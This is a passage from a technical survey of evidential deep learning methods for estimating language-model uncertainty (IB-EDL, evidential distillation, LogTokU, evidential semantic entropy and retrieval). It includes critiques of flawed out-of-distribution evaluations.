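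Another difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", so the next token is uncertain even though all three openings lead to the same answer. A model that has learned a popular misconception can also be nearly certain of every token in a false answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the whole answer is one letter, so evidential methods for language models started with them.

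### Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B). Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, and they did it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They kept only the logits for the option letters and converted these into evidence with softplus.

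Their method, IB-EDL, adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much the output depends on the details of the input. For each option j, the last layer outputs a mean score μ_j and a spread σ_j. During training, the method draws 20 noisy scores from a normal distribution with this mean and spread, converts each into evidence, and averages the usual expected squared error. It then adds

β × ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 2 log σ_j)

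Apart from a constant, the sum is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. Large evidence requires a large μ_j, so this term, unlike the 2018 penalty, limits the evidence for the correct answer.

The table shows Llama3-8B's averages over six multiple-choice datasets, five on science and common sense and one on reading comprehension. The speeds are for only one of these datasets. Laplace-LoRA is a Bayesian method that estimates a distribution over the adapters' weights.

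| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Questions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.3% | 11.4% | 70 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 87.2% | 11.4% | 10 |
| Ensemble of three | 87.2% | 10.3% | 26 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.8% | 6.6% | 6 |
| Original evidential loss | 86.8% | 7.6% | 69 |
| R-EDL | 87.1% | 5.0% | 69 |
| IB-EDL | 87.7% | 3.4% | 68 |

IB-EDL had the lowest calibration error and was almost as fast as ordinary fine-tuning. But it wasn't compared with temperature scaling, which takes almost no compute and greatly reduced calibration error in the driving experiments.

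The size of u still depends on the penalty weight β. Li and colleagues tuned β separately for each model and dataset, and for Llama3-8B it ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.00009. For a four-option question with a clear answer, the loss is lowest at roughly 89 units of evidence with the smallest β and 22 with the largest, ignoring the noise and any evidence for wrong options. Theorists found the same dependence on a penalty weight in earlier evidential losses. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which uses IB-EDL in its comparisons, also tunes β for every model and dataset.

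Li and colleagues also changed 30% of the training labels at random. IB-EDL was then more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets with Llama3-8B, but its calibration error was higher on five of them, including 17.4% against 3.7% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Li and colleagues compared calibration only among the evidential methods in this test, on the grounds that the others were less accurate. A model trained on many wrong labels probably learns to expect errors that the test set doesn't contain, which would make it underconfident.

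Evidential uncertainty in language models can also reflect a text's class rather than the individual text. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that the Dirichlet strength sometimes helped identify the class, especially in older language models that encode text rather than generate it. They attributed this to differences in how hard the classes are to classify.

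### Inflated OOD scores

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and used other question sets as unfamiliar inputs. For Llama3-8B, IB-EDL's AUROC for detecting these inputs by u ranged from 85% to 95%. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that these scores came largely from a mismatch in the number of answer options. The released code scored OpenBookQA with four options and the unfamiliar sets with five.

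Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar question each have a Dirichlet strength of 10. With K = 4, both get u = 0.4. If the code counts five options for the unfamiliar question and leaves its strength unchanged, its u becomes 0.5. When most questions have similar values of u, a shift of this size separates the two groups almost completely. In one test, McNamara raised the count for the unfamiliar questions from four to eight, and the AUROC rose from 58% to 93%, although the model's predictions did not change. Adding empty options to both groups did not change the AUROC.

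McNamara reran the released code with both counts. ARC is a collection of school science questions, split into an easy and a hard part, and over 99% of the questions have four options. The other datasets test common sense and mathematics.

| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options | Original evidential loss, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard | 96.7% | 67.0% | 60.1% |
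| ARC, easy | 96.1% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 94.1% | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics | 97.9% | 86.5% | 91.8% |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so McNamara had to remove those whose answer was E. The original code already used four options for mathematics, and McNamara tried five only to measure the effect. Li and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 91% on mathematics for ordinary fine-tuning by top probability, so neither evidential method has a clear advantage there.

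The low corrected scores on ARC may not be a failure, because Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama3-8B answered 88% of the easy ARC questions correctly, compared with 89% on OpenBookQA, so there was little reason to expect higher uncertainty on ARC's easy questions. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, the corrected AUROC on easy ARC was only 41%, meaning the supposedly unfamiliar questions usually got lower uncertainty than the familiar ones.

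The mistake seems to have started in the code for Laplace-LoRA and spread to at least two later projects. It affected every method in each comparison, so it doesn't by itself explain why IB-EDL ranked first. IB-EDL was still better calibrated in McNamara's three reruns, with a calibration error of about 3%, against 4% to 5% for the original loss. However, the original loss gave a slightly better log loss each time.

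### Distilling many predictions into one

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation, which Shen and colleagues had used for image classifiers, to language models. They took many predictions for each text from a slow "teacher" and trained a "student" to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits them. One teacher was Mistral 7B with 10 to 20 differently worded prompts. The other was the same model with adapter weights drawn by Laplace-LoRA. If p_n is the teacher's nth probability vector and w_n its weight, the loss for one text is

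−log Γ(S) + Σ_k log Γ(α_k) − Σ_n w_n Σ_k (α_k − 1) log p_nk

This is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's predictions under the student's distribution. The student needs only one pass, which made it 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble on four text-classification datasets. On Amazon reviews, the time fell from 4,336 seconds to 252, and the student's accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.9% for the teacher.

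Nemani and colleagues also trained a softmax student on the teacher's average probabilities, which was just as fast as the Dirichlet student and almost equally accurate. The Dirichlet student had lower calibration error on three of the four datasets when the students learned from prompts, but the softmax student had lower error on three of the four when they learned from Laplace-LoRA. The second-order distribution therefore adds little if only calibrated probabilities are needed.

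It could still help with unfamiliar texts. Nemani and colleagues trained the students on Amazon reviews and tested them on three other datasets, using total uncertainty:

| Unfamiliar texts | Prompt ensemble | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40% | 45% | 82% |
| YouTube comments | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Yahoo questions | 90% | 83% | 100% |

The Yahoo result has the same fault that McNamara found, because Yahoo has ten classes and Amazon has two. The entropy of two classes can't exceed 0.69, while the Dirichlet student's average on Yahoo was 2.16. The other two results are more interesting, but a student that beats its teacher by 42 points hasn't simply copied the teacher's uncertainty. On YouTube comments, the student's average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.57, against 0.17 for the teacher, and its epistemic uncertainty was 0.03, against 0.08. Nemani and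 colleagues attribute the better detection to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet output.

The student's output also limits how much disagreement it can represent, because every α_k is at least 1. If half the prompts give a review a 95% chance of being positive and the other half give it 5%, the closest the student can get is a flat distribution, which has a mutual information of 0.19, compared with 0.49 for the prompts.

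### Logits as evidence

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so other methods treat the logits of an existing model as evidence. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) motivate this approach with examples showing that a low probability can mean there are several good answers rather than a lack of knowledge. When asked to name a US president, LLaMA-2 gave the most likely first name a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned many correct answers. When asked about the future of the universe, it gave one hypothesis a high probability.

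Their method, LogTokU, keeps only the K tokens with the highest logits, which avoids the vocabulary problem. It uses these logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and takes its expected entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty is

EU = K / Σ_k (z_k + 1)

This is Sensoy and colleagues' formula for u with the logits as evidence, or 1 / (mean of the K logits + 1). A token's reliability is 1 / (aleatoric × epistemic), so a token counts as unreliable mainly when both uncertainties are high. A response's reliability is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens. Ma and colleagues used the answer about the universe to show that high probability can mislead, but by this measure that answer also counts as fairly reliable, because its aleatoric uncertainty is low.

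A more basic objection is that softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Ma and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that training does constrain the level. They split the ordinary cross-entropy loss into an evidential loss and a remainder that supposedly penalises large logits.

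Splitting the loss into an evidential part and a remainder doesn't solve the problem. If the first token is correct, moving the logits from (20, 18) to (30, 28) raises the evidential part from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the remainder from −0.517 to −0.533, so the total stays at 0.127. The gradient of the total loss for each logit is the token's probability minus its label. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never directly raises or lowers the overall level of the logits.

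The overall level of the logits might still be informative for other reasons. For example, penalties on large weights could keep the average logit near zero, so that a token's logit would roughly measure how far it is above the average for the vocabulary. Subtracting the average logit before applying LogTokU would remove the arbitrary part of the level. If the method still worked equally well, its usefulness would not depend on the overall level.

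*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) learns a transformation of a pretrained model's logits. Its supplement reports that multiplying the logits by a single number is often enough, and acknowledges that the benefits are largely empirical. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the approach to models that don't reveal their logits. It trains a second model to reproduce their responses and uses that model's logits instead. These logits come from a different model, and their level is no better determined.

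Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Token probability | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 61.4% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 71.8% |
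| LLaMA2 13B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA3 3B | 66.7% | 68.6% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 64.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 61.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 69.7% |

LogTokU scored highest for every model, beating token entropy by 2 to 7 points. In a second experiment, models labelled the emotions in tweets and used the uncertainty to decide whether to add a second label. LogTokU again scored highest for all six models. But the rival rules used the top label's probability or the entropy, although the second label's probability seems a more natural guide to whether to add it.

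### Uncertainty about the answer

Semantic entropy, the weakest method in most rows of the table, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. It samples several complete answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. This requires several generations per question and a way to compare meanings, while LogTokU needs only the original response. TruthfulQA is a hard test for semantic entropy because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat the same false answer in every sample. Results on one dataset of this kind can't show that LogTokU is better in general.

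Evidence theory can also improve semantic entropy. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues object that the usual calculation ignores answers the model could have given but that weren't sampled. Suppose two sampled answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling them to 0.75 and 0.25 hides the remaining 0.6. A mass function can assign that 0.6 to the whole set of answers as ignorance. This method puts the uncertainty mass on answers rather than tokens, and it doesn't depend on the level of the logits.

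Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classes this with LogTokU as a token-level method, but notes that the chosen token stands in for meaning. Models can also state their confidence in words, which requires no access to logits, but *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such statements as often unstable and poorly calibrated. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues list stated confidence among their baselines, so their results don't show how it compares.

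Longer answers are even harder, because one wrong step can make a calculation wrong even when all its other tokens are predictable. *TokUR*, which does not use Dirichlet distributions, makes small random changes to the model's weights, measures how each token's probabilities vary, and combines the results over a whole mathematical solution. Li and colleagues left text generation to future work, and Nemani and colleagues tested only classification.

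### Images and retrieved documents

Models that take both images and text can contradict themselves or lack information. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) uses the conflict term from Dempster's rule to detect descriptions that don't match the picture. Huang and colleagues also measure ignorance. They treat every feature that enters the model's last layer as evidence for or against each token. Evidence with weight e becomes a belief mass of 1 − exp(−e), so a weight of 2 gives a mass of 0.86 and leaves 0.14 uncommitted. The method then combines the masses with Dempster's rule and compares the evidence for and against each token, using one pass and no training.

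They tested four open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on hallucinations, harmful requests designed to evade safeguards, deliberately altered images and unfamiliar images. Conflict improved the AUROC by 10.4% over strong baselines, and ignorance improved it by 7.5%. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a score of 70% to 77%. Hallucinations tended to have high conflict and unfamiliar images high ignorance, a distinction that the 2018 network largely fails to make. But Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, and the features all come from the same network processing the same image. The results support using conflict and ignorance as warning scores, but they don't show that the belief masses are the right size.

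Many systems search for relevant passages and give them to the language model before it answers. These retrieved passages are closer to the separate witnesses for whom Jøsang designed his calculus. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) uses a small evaluator model to convert each passage into evidence for a Dirichlet distribution, so a lack of support produces a high uncertainty u. This evidence comes from the evaluator's judgement rather than from counted observations. Web pages often contain text copied from other pages, however, and a system that adds the evidence from two copies of the same article counts it twice.
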